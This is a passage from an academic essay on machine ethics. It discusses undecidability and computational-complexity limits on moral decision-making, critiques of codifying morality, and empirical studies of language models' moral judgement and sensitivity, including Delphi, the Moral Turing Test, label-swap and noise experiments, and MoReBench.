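Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost everything that programs do. Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that a property of a program's input-output behaviour is decidable only if every program has it or none does. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever recommends sinking an occupied boat. To find out whether some program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P and, if P stops, recommends sinking an occupied boat. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether P stops, but Turing proved that no checker can do that for every P.

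Fox stresses that the theorem rules out an algorithm that works for *every* program, but does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints "call the coordinator" can see that it will never recommend sinking a boat.

### The suspect engineer

Englert and colleagues devised a moral case in which one option is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance, but no computer can always tell which option is right. A railway is about to install automatic controls for a switch. The engineer who wrote the software is a known villain who seems to have repented. She has handed over the source code, and a robot has to decide whether to keep her in custody. The robot should release her if no signals could make her software send a train onto the track where people are working, and hold her otherwise.

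The robot could try one sequence of signals after another, which would eventually expose any malicious program. But if the software is harmless, the testing never ends and an innocent engineer stays in custody forever. A better method might handle more cases, but none can handle every case, so any robot will release some guilty engineers or hold some innocent ones.

The question is still undecidable if the engineer promises that her program runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues include this promise because software for a railway switch has to respond promptly, so it can't get stuck in a loop. For any program P, the engineer could write switch software that counts the signals it has received, runs P for that many steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if P has stopped by then. This software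 always responds promptly, but some sequence of signals leads it to kill the workers if, and only if, P eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software could therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof is sound, but the moral part of the case is trivial. Nobody disputes that the robot should free an innocent engineer and hold a guilty one. The moral question is undecidable only because it depends on an undecidable fact about her software.

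It is also unclear whether a human guard would do any better, and Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about this. Fox gives a reason to think humans share the limit. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate any function that a physical system can. If the thesis is true and brains are physical systems, no guard can judge every possible program correctly. The thesis is a widely held belief about physics, not a theorem, so someone could reject it. But the halting problem doesn't show that human minds can calculate more than computers can, so anyone who wants undecidability to separate people from machines needs another argument for that.

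The proof also assumes that the sequence of signals can grow without limit. A real controller has a fixed amount of memory, so it has a finite number of possible states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. With 300 bits of memory there are about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The question is therefore decidable for a real machine but may well be intractable.

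A guard can, however, refuse software. Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons, but for intelligent machines in general they recommend that producers supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical and always ends. A railway that refused all software without a proof would never have to solve the halting problem, though it would reject some harmless programs.

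Press coverage made the result sound more sweeping. Motherboard began its report by saying that a principle of computability "will prevent artificial intelligence programs from correctly determining whether or not to kill". Near the end, it acknowledged that programmers can still prove particular programs correct. Englert and colleagues feared a worse misreading, in which a government might excuse a war crime by its robots as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem would not support this excuse, because it does not imply that any particular failure was unavoidable.

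### Machines that learned their morals

Passamonti (2024) goes further, arguing from the halting problem that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up can't replicate human moral reasoning and don't count as moral agents. In Passamonti's example, a military drone's target is using human shields. No method can predict in every case whether the drone's reasoning will end, so nobody can guarantee that it will reach a decision. Passamonti accepts that such a machine can still decide some cases.

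This argument seems to me to be the weakest of the three.

The halting problem concerns all possible programs, and the drone runs only one. Its makers can guarantee a decision by adding a timer that makes the drone hold fire if it hasn't chosen another action when time runs out. Many neural networks don't need a timer, because they perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations on each input before producing an output. A language model that reasons before answering can run for longer, but its operators can limit how long it reasons.

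None of this guarantees a good decision. Winfield's robot finished its calculations on time and still let both stand-ins fall into the hole. But making a bad decision is a different failure from never reaching one, and humans can fail in both ways. A commander, for example, might agonise over the human shields until it is too late to act.

### Whether a deadline makes morality checkable

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary superintelligent machine would harm people. Fox objected that Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Speed isn't such a trait, since two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other a year.

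The speed of a decision matters morally. Fox illustrates this with an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, which has less than a second to choose between going over a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, and colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If it deliberates too long, it goes over the bluff. Fox conjectures that a machine must decide within some time limit to count as moral. If so, being moral depends on more than inputs and outputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

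That doesn't make morality checkable, and Fox leaves the question open. The railway case gives some reason for pessimism. All the switch programs in that proof are fast, but no algorithm can tell which of them would ever kill the workers. So if being moral includes never doing some forbidden thing, a time limit that grows with the length of the input doesn't make it possible to check whether a program is moral.

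A fixed deadline helps in principle. A bus that must choose within one second can take in only a limited amount of data, so there are finitely many situations to check from any given starting state. In practice there are far too many, because even a black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions.

The more relevant task for engineers is to build one machine and prove something about it. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that people don't have to control a machine that has arrived from outer space. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "never send a train onto the closed track." "Treat patients fairly" is not exact enough. Modern learned systems are even harder to prove things about because their own makers often don't understand how they work.

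### Fifty possible rescues

Most moral decisions don't require anyone to judge arbitrary software, so intractability is probably the more important limit in practice. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines how the work needed to find the right answer grows with the size of the problem under different moral theories. The analysis assumes that somebody has already turned the moral problem into a well-defined computational one, that the machine must find the exact best answer, and that it may face the worst case.

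In computer science, a problem in the class P has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are, which would mean that no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem that quickly.

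Consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, gives the simplest example. Suppose the relief coordinator has an oracle that instantly reveals how good any plan's outcome would be. If the coordinator can carry out only one of *n* possible rescues, the oracle has to evaluate *n* plans. If the coordinator can carry out any combination, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans, because each rescue is either included or left out, and doing nothing doesn't count.

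Looking at each rescue once is often not enough, because their values don't add up. Clearing a road may help nobody by itself but make three other rescues possible. Two rescues may each be worthwhile, but doing both may be pointless if they send help to the same house.

With 50 possible rescues there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that evaluated a billion per second would need 13 days, by which time the flood would be over. With 60 rescues it would need about 36 years. (Stenseke does the same calculation for salad bar ingredients, but mistakenly prints 37 billion years for 60.) If the order of the rescues also matters, the number of plans grows even faster. Four rescues can be combined in 15 ways, or 64 if order counts.

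Real coordinators don't have an oracle, and predicting outcomes is hard too. These are some of the results that Stenseke collects:

| Task | Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how likely an outcome is | A network of causes and effects with known probabilities and no restriction on how they connect | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Find the best strategy over a fixed period | The planner sees only part of the situation, which changes by chance | PSPACE-complete |
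| Find the best strategy with no end date | The same | Undecidable |
| Judge a given plan by its total utility | The plan and the values are given | PSPACE-complete |
| Judge a given plan by whether its acts are permissible | The plan and the rules are given | Linear time |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists believe they are harder than the problems in NP.

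The undecidable row is arguably a better example than the suspect engineer, because the difficulty comes from planning for an unlimited future rather than from somebody's software. But the undecidability applies to finding the exact best strategy. A planner that gives steadily less weight to later outcomes can ignore everything beyond some distant date and still get as close as needed to the best strategy. A consequentialist who thinks suffering matters equally whenever it happens can't use that method.

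### Rules and virtues

If a machine has stored rules that give the right action for every situation, looking up the action takes little computation. But someone has to work out those actions beforehand, and the machine has to recognise which situation it is in. Stenseke argues that human laws seem simple to follow partly because courts do the difficult work of interpreting them.

How much work it takes to apply the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", depends on whose preferences a machine checks. If it checks each possible action only against its own preferences, the work is small, but it gets some cases badly wrong. For example, a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If it checks each action against the preferences of everyone affected, then two actions and eight billion people with five preferences each require 80 billion checks.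 At a billion checks per second, that takes 80 seconds, but finding out the preferences of eight billion people would be much harder.

A machine might take on the harder task of finding the rules that would be best if everybody followed them. Game theorists study a related problem. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Finding any one *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow a shared signal such as a traffic light, is much easier, but finding the best one is also NP-hard in most of the cases researchers have studied.

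How long a machine needs to settle a moral question also depends on the logic in which a programmer writes the rules. In many of the logics that philosophers use for necessity and obligation, checking whether a formula is true in every possible situation is PSPACE-complete. Some versions of defeasible rules, which handle exceptions, are tractable, but only because they restrict what the programmer can express.

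Virtue ethics judges actions by the character they come from. Stenseke's analysis of it concentrates on learning, since people acquire virtues through experience. A natural measure of the difficulty is the number of examples a learner needs before it gets new cases right. Even a good learning method can require far too many if the selection of examples is unhelpful. Stenseke counts learning among the sources of intractability and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

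That conclusion is plausible, but it concerns perfection. We can infer little from worst-case results about how hard typical cases are, and many moral decisions involve only a few options. The coordinator with one boat and two groups in danger, for example, can easily list the alternatives.

### What "NP-hard" implies

Stenseke treats problems without a polynomial-time algorithm as taking exponential time or longer, but running times can also fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2 to the power of √*n* eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet when *n* is 100 it is about a thousand steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

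If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, then showing that a moral problem is NP-hard therefore shows only that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, not that it needs exponential time.

This doesn't help the coordinator with 50 options and an oracle, however. If each combination's value could be anything, regardless of the others, the planner must check every one, because any it skips might be the best. This follows from counting and doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Real floods have more structure, so a planner that knows which rescues share a road or a boat can rule out many combinations without evaluating them.

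### Settling for less than the best

Programmers usually deal with an intractable problem by giving up on finding the best answer. An *approximation algorithm* runs quickly and guarantees an answer within a fixed distance of the best one.

Suppose the coordinator's boat has fuel for ten hours, and the rescues now affect one another only by using fuel. Choosing the set that saves the most people is NP-hard. A program that starts with the rescue that saves the most people per hour, and continues down the list while the fuel lasts, can save far fewer people than the best plan would. If one trip saves two people in an hour and another saves ten people in ten hours, the program picks the short trip, leaves too little fuel for the long one, and saves two people instead of ten. But if it compares its plan with the single trip that saves the most people, and picks the better of the two, it always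 saves at least half as many people as the best plan would.

A guarantee of at least half the best result may not be good enough. If the best plan would save 100 people, an algorithm with this guarantee could choose a plan that leaves 50 of them behind, and the guarantee doesn't determine which 50. As Stenseke points out, somebody has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable, and the answer may vary from case to case. Using the algorithm depends on already having an answer to this further moral question.

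Some problems are hard even to approximate. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and a child nobody is watching may be getting into mischief. Deciding whom to watch next is a version of the "restless bandit" problem, which is PSPACE-hard to approximate in general. A relief coordinator faces something similar with families nobody has checked on since the morning. A program can still use rules of thumb that tend to work, but nobody can guarantee how close they come to the best answer.

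Moor replied to the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics by saying that people also act well without an algorithm for the best answer. This seems right, and it fits how many consequentialists understand their own theory. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a procedure to carry out before each one. An action can meet a standard even if nobody could have calculated beforehand that it would. However, Moor's reply does not show that a machine's shortcuts are as good as a person's, which would need separate testing for each kind of decision.

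Less computing power can sometimes lead to better behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If two perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will betray each other in the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they betray each other from the start. Stenseke describes a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman, who showed that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

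## Learning moral judgement from examples and recognising what matters

A program that applies principles still needs someone to describe the case to it. A machine with *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them, would need much less help. Most researchers who want such a machine have given up on written rules and instead train models on examples of human judgement. Decades earlier, some philosophers had argued that written rules could never capture moral judgement.

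### Why the rules run out

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) gives the classic argument that moral knowledge can't be codified. In his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what other people's situations require of her. However carefully she tried to write down everything she knows about kindness as a set of rules, she would meet cases where following them mechanically struck her as wrong. This needn't mean she had changed her mind about kindness. McDowell's explanation is that no formula can capture what she knows.

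McDowell argued that a kind person's judgements can avoid being arbitrary without following a rule, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is learning to count in twos gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can restate the rule, but the pupil can misread the restatement too, so eventually the teacher has to rely on the pupil finding the same next step natural as everybody else does. If even counting depends on shared reactions, the lack of a formula for kindness is no evidence that kind people judge arbitrarily.

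Jonathan Dancy's *particularism*, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on having a supply of principles, rests on the claim that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A crowd's pleasure is normally a reason to hold an event, but if the event is a public hanging, the crowd's pleasure makes it worse. Dancy's claim goes further than Ross, who thought that a duty could be outweighed but always counted in the same direction.

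This is a problem for a program like JEREMY, which would add the crowd's enjoyment to the total in favour of the hanging. Its programmers could make an exception for cruel pleasures, but then the program would have to recognise cruelty. A rule in plain descriptive words will get some cases wrong, and a rule that uses moral words like "cruel" requires the judgement it was supposed to replace.

Particularism is controversial. Defenders of principles can reply that Dancy described the feature too loosely, and that *innocent* pleasure always counts in favour of an act. They may well be right, but the programmers still need a program that can tell which pleasures are innocent.

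### Whether learning gets round the problem

If uncodifiability excludes finite procedures of every kind, then no neural network can judge every case as a morally competent person would, even though a trained network has no list of moral rules. A network is a finite set of numbers with a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. If one did match that person's judgement in every case, its numbers would be a finite set of rules that captured her judgement, although nobody could read them.

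McDowell's argument doesn't support a claim that strong. He was thinking of codes that people write and apply. Even if all of those failed, a formula with billions of numbers could still succeed.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that right acts must share a pattern. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. This would be very hard to explain if right acts had nothing in common. If the argument is correct, a machine might find the pattern too.

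McDowell could accept that there is a pattern but add that only someone with human concerns can see it. A machine without those concerns might then match every example it had seen and still go wrong on a new case, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004. Researchers can test whether this happens, though most of this debate can't be tested.

### Delphi

Liwei Jiang and colleagues released a model called Delphi in 2021 and published a journal version of their research in 2025. They started with a language model already trained on general text and common-sense questions, then trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, compiled from five existing datasets. Crowdworkers supplied many of the judgements, and some of the situations came from online forums and advice columns.

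During training, the model is given a situation, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the human answer, perhaps "it's rude", more probable. After a great many adjustments, the model also gives plausible answers about situations that weren't in the training data, even though no one has stated a principle at any point.

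Delphi could handle some of the reversals that interested Dancy. It rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad, although nobody had written a rule about fake news and friendship. In the 2021 tests, human annotators accepted 92.1% of its answers and 52.3% of those from GPT-3, a much larger general model with no special training in moral judgement.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with people, who can be wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare a model that is accurate in this sense to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. Such a model would reproduce common mistakes, like the belief that multiplication always makes a number bigger, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Whose norms a model should learn is a separate problem, since the people it learns from have particular cultural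 backgrounds. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, cite research suggesting that Delphi leaned towards liberal Western views and put autonomy above community and divinity.

Delphi made some errors that the crowdworkers would not have made. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil had asked Delphi about killing one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no if the killing would save one person, yes if it would save 100, and no again if it would save 101. It is hard to think of a moral theory that would justify changing the answer between 100 and 101, and the mistake looks a lot like the pupil's. Delphi also treated a Black man walking towards you at night as more worrying than a white man doing the same. That kind of error is more familiar, and it probably did come from people.

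According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, researchers in 2022 tested whether models could identify when someone should break a rule. They found that the models relied on literal rules and on associations with particular keywords rather than on the rules' purpose. A year later, another team combined GPT-4 with features taken from moral psychology and beat the previous best score on the same test by 20 points. So the reliance on keywords was at least partly a weakness of the models available in 2022.

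### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen and two co-authors proposed a moral version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation about morality from a person's. Because a machine might fail by being too good, they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judges decide whose answers are morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4. Their final sample was 286 American adults (the paper's abstract gives 299). Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best-rated answer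 from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates.

The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated whoever wrote GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational than the student, and as a better person. They found no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Over the ten pairs, the typical participant chose GPT-4's passage over the student's three more times than the reverse for intelligence, and only once more for virtue.

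Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. About 70% said afterwards that word choice had helped them, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. The higher quality of GPT-4's passages may also have helped participants identify them.

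So GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one. This result is mainly of historical interest, since the model is several generations old and few people would now be surprised that a chatbot can write a better paragraph than an undergraduate. The test was also quite easy. It described each act in a sentence or two with no irrelevant details, and almost anyone can see why an act like armed robbery is wrong.

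### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *Nature* that results like these show only *moral performance* (producing morally appropriate outputs), not *moral competence* (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that a model can "perform well but not understand".

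The distinction affects how well a model handles unfamiliar cases. A model might advise against armed robbery because robbery frightens and endangers people, or because the word "gunpoint" usually appears near the word "wrong". Both models give the same advice, but only the first is likely to recognise that an actor who holds another at gunpoint in a play is doing nothing wrong. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well once people use it widely.

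Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for moral judgement. One is that a language model may give a good answer by imitation, because its training data included most of the moral test questions experts have devised, along with commentary on them. They recommend new questions, written so that a model will get them wrong if it gives the answer the questioner seems to want.

Morality also has many dimensions, and the importance of each depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether somebody lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would vary many such details, some relevant and some not, and check that the answers change only when they should. This is close to Dancy's point, but researchers here use it to design a test rather than to object to having one.

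The remaining difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business, and no test design can remove these differences. Haas and colleagues think writing tests for different cultures may take a global effort.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be. Competence in this sense requires the relevant considerations to actually produce the answer, but it doesn't require consciousness. A model's own account of its reasons may not reveal whether those considerations produced its answer.

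### Changing the labels

One way to detect that a model lacks moral competence is to change a detail that obviously doesn't matter. Oh and Demberg did this with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone will die whichever way it goes. An earlier researcher had put such dilemmas to several language models, labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", and inferred from their choices whom each model preferred to save.

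Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment on one of those models, LLaMA2-7B, and got virtually the same preferences. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always either picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, whoever was in the car. Its apparent preference between old and young lives was mostly a preference for a particular label.

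LLaMA2-7B was a small model even in 2023, so this result may be weak evidence about current ones. But larger models have had milder versions of the problem. MINT Lab describes a study that gave 20 models dilemmas where both options are defensible. The best models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

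Another study in the MINT Lab overview compared the general values that models endorsed with their judgements of particular cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their stated values explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgements. People's stated values explained more, though still only 17–38%.

### Noisy cases

People who see someone lying injured in the street notice the injury and ignore irrelevant details, such as what day it is. Written test cases leave out such details, so readers have much less to sort through. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues ran two experiments, differing mainly in the cases used, to find out how models would do without this help.

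One experiment used 12 cases from published datasets. Six models and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions about each case, including which of its features were morally relevant and how much each one mattered. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had produced them. Four of the models beat the human answers on picking out relevant features, and the other two did about as well. No model did significantly worse than people on any question.

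The other experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. The researchers had removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance dropped the most from the old cases to the new ones. From the published estimates, judges would have preferred its list of features to the human one about 54% of the time on the old cases and 41% on the new ones.

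That is a real reversal, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Kilov and colleagues collected several human answers to each case and entered only the best, whereas they used each model's first attempt. The judges may also have been poor at recognising quality. They rated professional philosophers' answers to the new cases no higher than anyone else's, although philosophers may be no better at this than other people.

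Some of the same researchers later reached a much more optimistic conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases written by a language model. The cases cover five broad kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in four social settings. The researchers added noise to each case by putting an unrelated emotional story in front of it, working irrelevant details into it, or placing it after an unrelated chat. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they made no moral difference.

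A model with moral sensitivity should list the same relevant features with and without the noise. To measure this, the researchers took these steps:

1. Ask the model for all the morally relevant features of the original case and of the noisy version.
2. Use a separate program to turn each feature into a long list of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. For each feature on one list, find the most similar feature on the other. Similarity has a maximum of 1.
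4. Average these scores, and do the same in the other direction.
5. Compare the result with a *floor*, which is the average score for lists from two unrelated cases.

The noise often changed how many features a model listed. Irrelevant detail, for example, did so for five of the eight models. But the content stayed much the same, and the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, against floors between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller model scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

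| | Experiment with new noisy cases | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 | 1,000 |
| Morally loaded words | Removed | Plentiful |
| Models | Six, from 2024 and early 2025 | Eight, from 2026 |
| Standard | Answers from ordinary people | The model's own answer without noise |
| Result | Three models worse than people, three no different | All eight well above the floor |

Newer models probably explain part of the disagreement, but the wording of the cases may explain more. The MORPH-1K researchers scored each case with a dictionary of over 3,000 words that people associate with moral concerns, rejected those that scored too low, and favoured the clearest examples. When they added noise, they kept the loaded words. A model could therefore do well by noticing words like "betrayed" and ignoring a story about somebody's holiday. In the earlier experiment, it had to recognise a betrayal without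 such a word to signal it. Both results can be true, and the earlier experiment is closer to what the relief coordinator has to do.

### What a stable answer leaves open

A model that always listed "harm, fairness, honesty, autonomy" would score perfectly for stability even though its answers did not depend on the case. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this and describe stability as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. They also accept that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure was too coarse to detect.

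A made-up example shows how coarse the measure could be. Suppose a model lists ten features of the flood, each of which normally has a match on the other list with a similarity of 0.86. After some noise, the model leaves out the failing generator, and the closest thing left on its list scores only 0.6. The average falls from 0.86 to 0.834, still far above the floor, so the two lists would count as nearly the same even though the model has missed the one fact that decides where the boat should go.

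Stable answers can also be wrong. In another study described by MINT Lab, researchers gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, where the posters had asked who was to blame. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.85 and Claude 0.89 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but agreement between different models never exceeded 0.34. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9%. Some of these conflicts may have no single right answer, but it seems unlikely that both models were usually right.

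Listing the same features may not lead to the same verdict. The emotional stories in MORPH-1K came from an experiment by Shaw and colleagues. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that the experiment found such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that weren't very ambiguous. Perhaps models notice the same things after reading a sad story but weigh them differently. If so, a model could pass a test of what it notices and still be easy to sway.

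### Deciding which changes should matter

A morally sensitive model should also change its answer when something relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang's leader if that is the only way to save the gang's hostages. They varied the dilemmas by making the benefits of killing explicit, describing the hostages' suffering vividly, or making the hostages members of the decision-maker's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act, such as killing the leader.

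A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found that their judgements shifted in the same direction as the models'. Making the hostages family members moved people most, by about 12 points, and spelling out the benefits moved them least, by about 8. But most of the models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift where people did, so matching human verdicts on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence of matching human judgement in general.

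It is unclear whether models should copy the human shifts. A strict utilitarian would say the hostages' lives matter equally whoever they are related to, while most people think parents owe more to their own children. The vivid description is even harder to classify. Kidnapped hostages were presumably terrified all along, so mentioning their screams could be seen as reminding the reader of something important or as manipulating the reader.

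Anyone who designs such a test therefore has to make moral judgements before testing starts. These are easy for some details, such as the day on which somebody tells a lie. But particularists would point out that no detail is irrelevant everywhere. The day of the week matters a great deal when a university with observant Jewish students schedules an exam on a Saturday. The experts who checked MORPH-1K had to judge each detail in its own case, and a program that did the checking would need the same ability that the test is supposed to measure.

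### Grading the reasoning

Most researchers have tested something simpler. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 75% compared the answers with some reference standard, such as the majority view of crowdworkers. Only 39% graded the quality of the reasoning. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones behind its verdict.

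Snoswell and colleagues think comparing a model's verdicts with a standard is often a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would instead ask whether the model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, justifies the ones it gives, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Delphi's answers about saving 100 and 101 people would fail the test of treating similar cases alike, whatever the right answer is.

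*MoReBench* grades how models reason about moral dilemmas. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) contrast it with tests that look mainly at outcomes in domains with objectively correct answers. MoReBench has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts, or about 23 per dilemma. A model writes an analysis of a dilemma, and another model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance.

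MINT Lab reports that the models tested met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. This looks like performance without competence, since the models had learned to write inoffensive analyses with little supporting argument.

Zhu and Lazar disputed this reading. They argued, in part, that the human experts had an easier task, because the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write criteria instead, the lists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the experts had included. The same models' essays had scored around 70%.

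They also argued that many of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's own instructions, which ask for points that most good answers would include. They had one model rewrite those criteria in more general terms and another check the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria in the public half of the dataset, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The criticism of the original criteria seems fair, but the new scores are hard to interpret. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria, higher than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2) and less than three points below the best model. The lists of criteria show the same pattern. Those from Mistral 7B, a small and by then very dated model, covered more of the experts' points than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are about as good at moral reasoning as large ones, or these tests have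 become too easy to show the difference.

The second explanation seems more likely, because making a criterion more general can remove the difficult part. For example, a criterion for the flood might require an analysis to mention that the nursing home's generator is failing. A more general version might require only that the analysis address the residents' safety. Almost any analysis would meet that version, including one that doesn't mention the generator.

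Zhu and Lazar's comparison gives some support to this worry. They looked for points that appeared only in the experts' lists or only in the models'. The models had far more of them, but many concerned good reasoning in general, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The experts had more points about particular effects on careers, relationships and institutions. The models seem very good at listing what a moral analysis should contain, but less reliable at identifying what is special about a given case. Nobody has yet had people write the same essays and graded them against the same criteria, so it isn't clear how much better a person would do.

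In all these tests, the model is told that it is dealing with a moral question. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that didn't give the model a ready-made problem. In that 2021 study, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put artificial agents into text adventure games, where most moves are harmless and a few involve theft or murder. The agents earned points for progress and had no instructions to look for moral problems. When the researchers added a model trained on moral judgements to steer the agents away from bad moves, immoral behaviour fell by 39%, and the agents played just as well.

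## Serving given values and choosing values

People, not the agents in those text games, decided that theft was wrong. Every machine described so far, from MedEthEx to the robot beside the hole, has depended on people in this way. Fossa, who objected to putting humans and machines on common scales, thinks this won't change. In his view, serving values and choosing them are different activities, and getting better at the first will never lead to the second.

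### Two activities

Fossa was arguing against the idea that an artificial moral agent is a double of a human one. One of his examples is a 2018 draft of ethics guidelines by an expert group advising the European Commission. The draft listed artificial moral agents among its long-term concerns, alongside artificial consciousness, and defined them as systems that form normative judgements autonomously and act on them. Fossa thinks definitions like this make machine ethics look like science fiction, when a more modest kind of artificial moral agent is perfectly possible. His argument goes roughly like this:

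1. Human moral life combines two activities. People try to live by their values, and they also keep asking what deserves to be valued.
2. People build artificial agents to carry out tasks. They expect the agent to do the task in line with values they already hold, and not to settle what those values should be.
3. An artificial agent therefore has only the first activity. Somebody has to define its values before programming them in or, if it learns them from data, approve what it has learned.
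4. Choosing values is not a more advanced form of conforming to them, so a machine can't reach it by gradually getting better at conforming.
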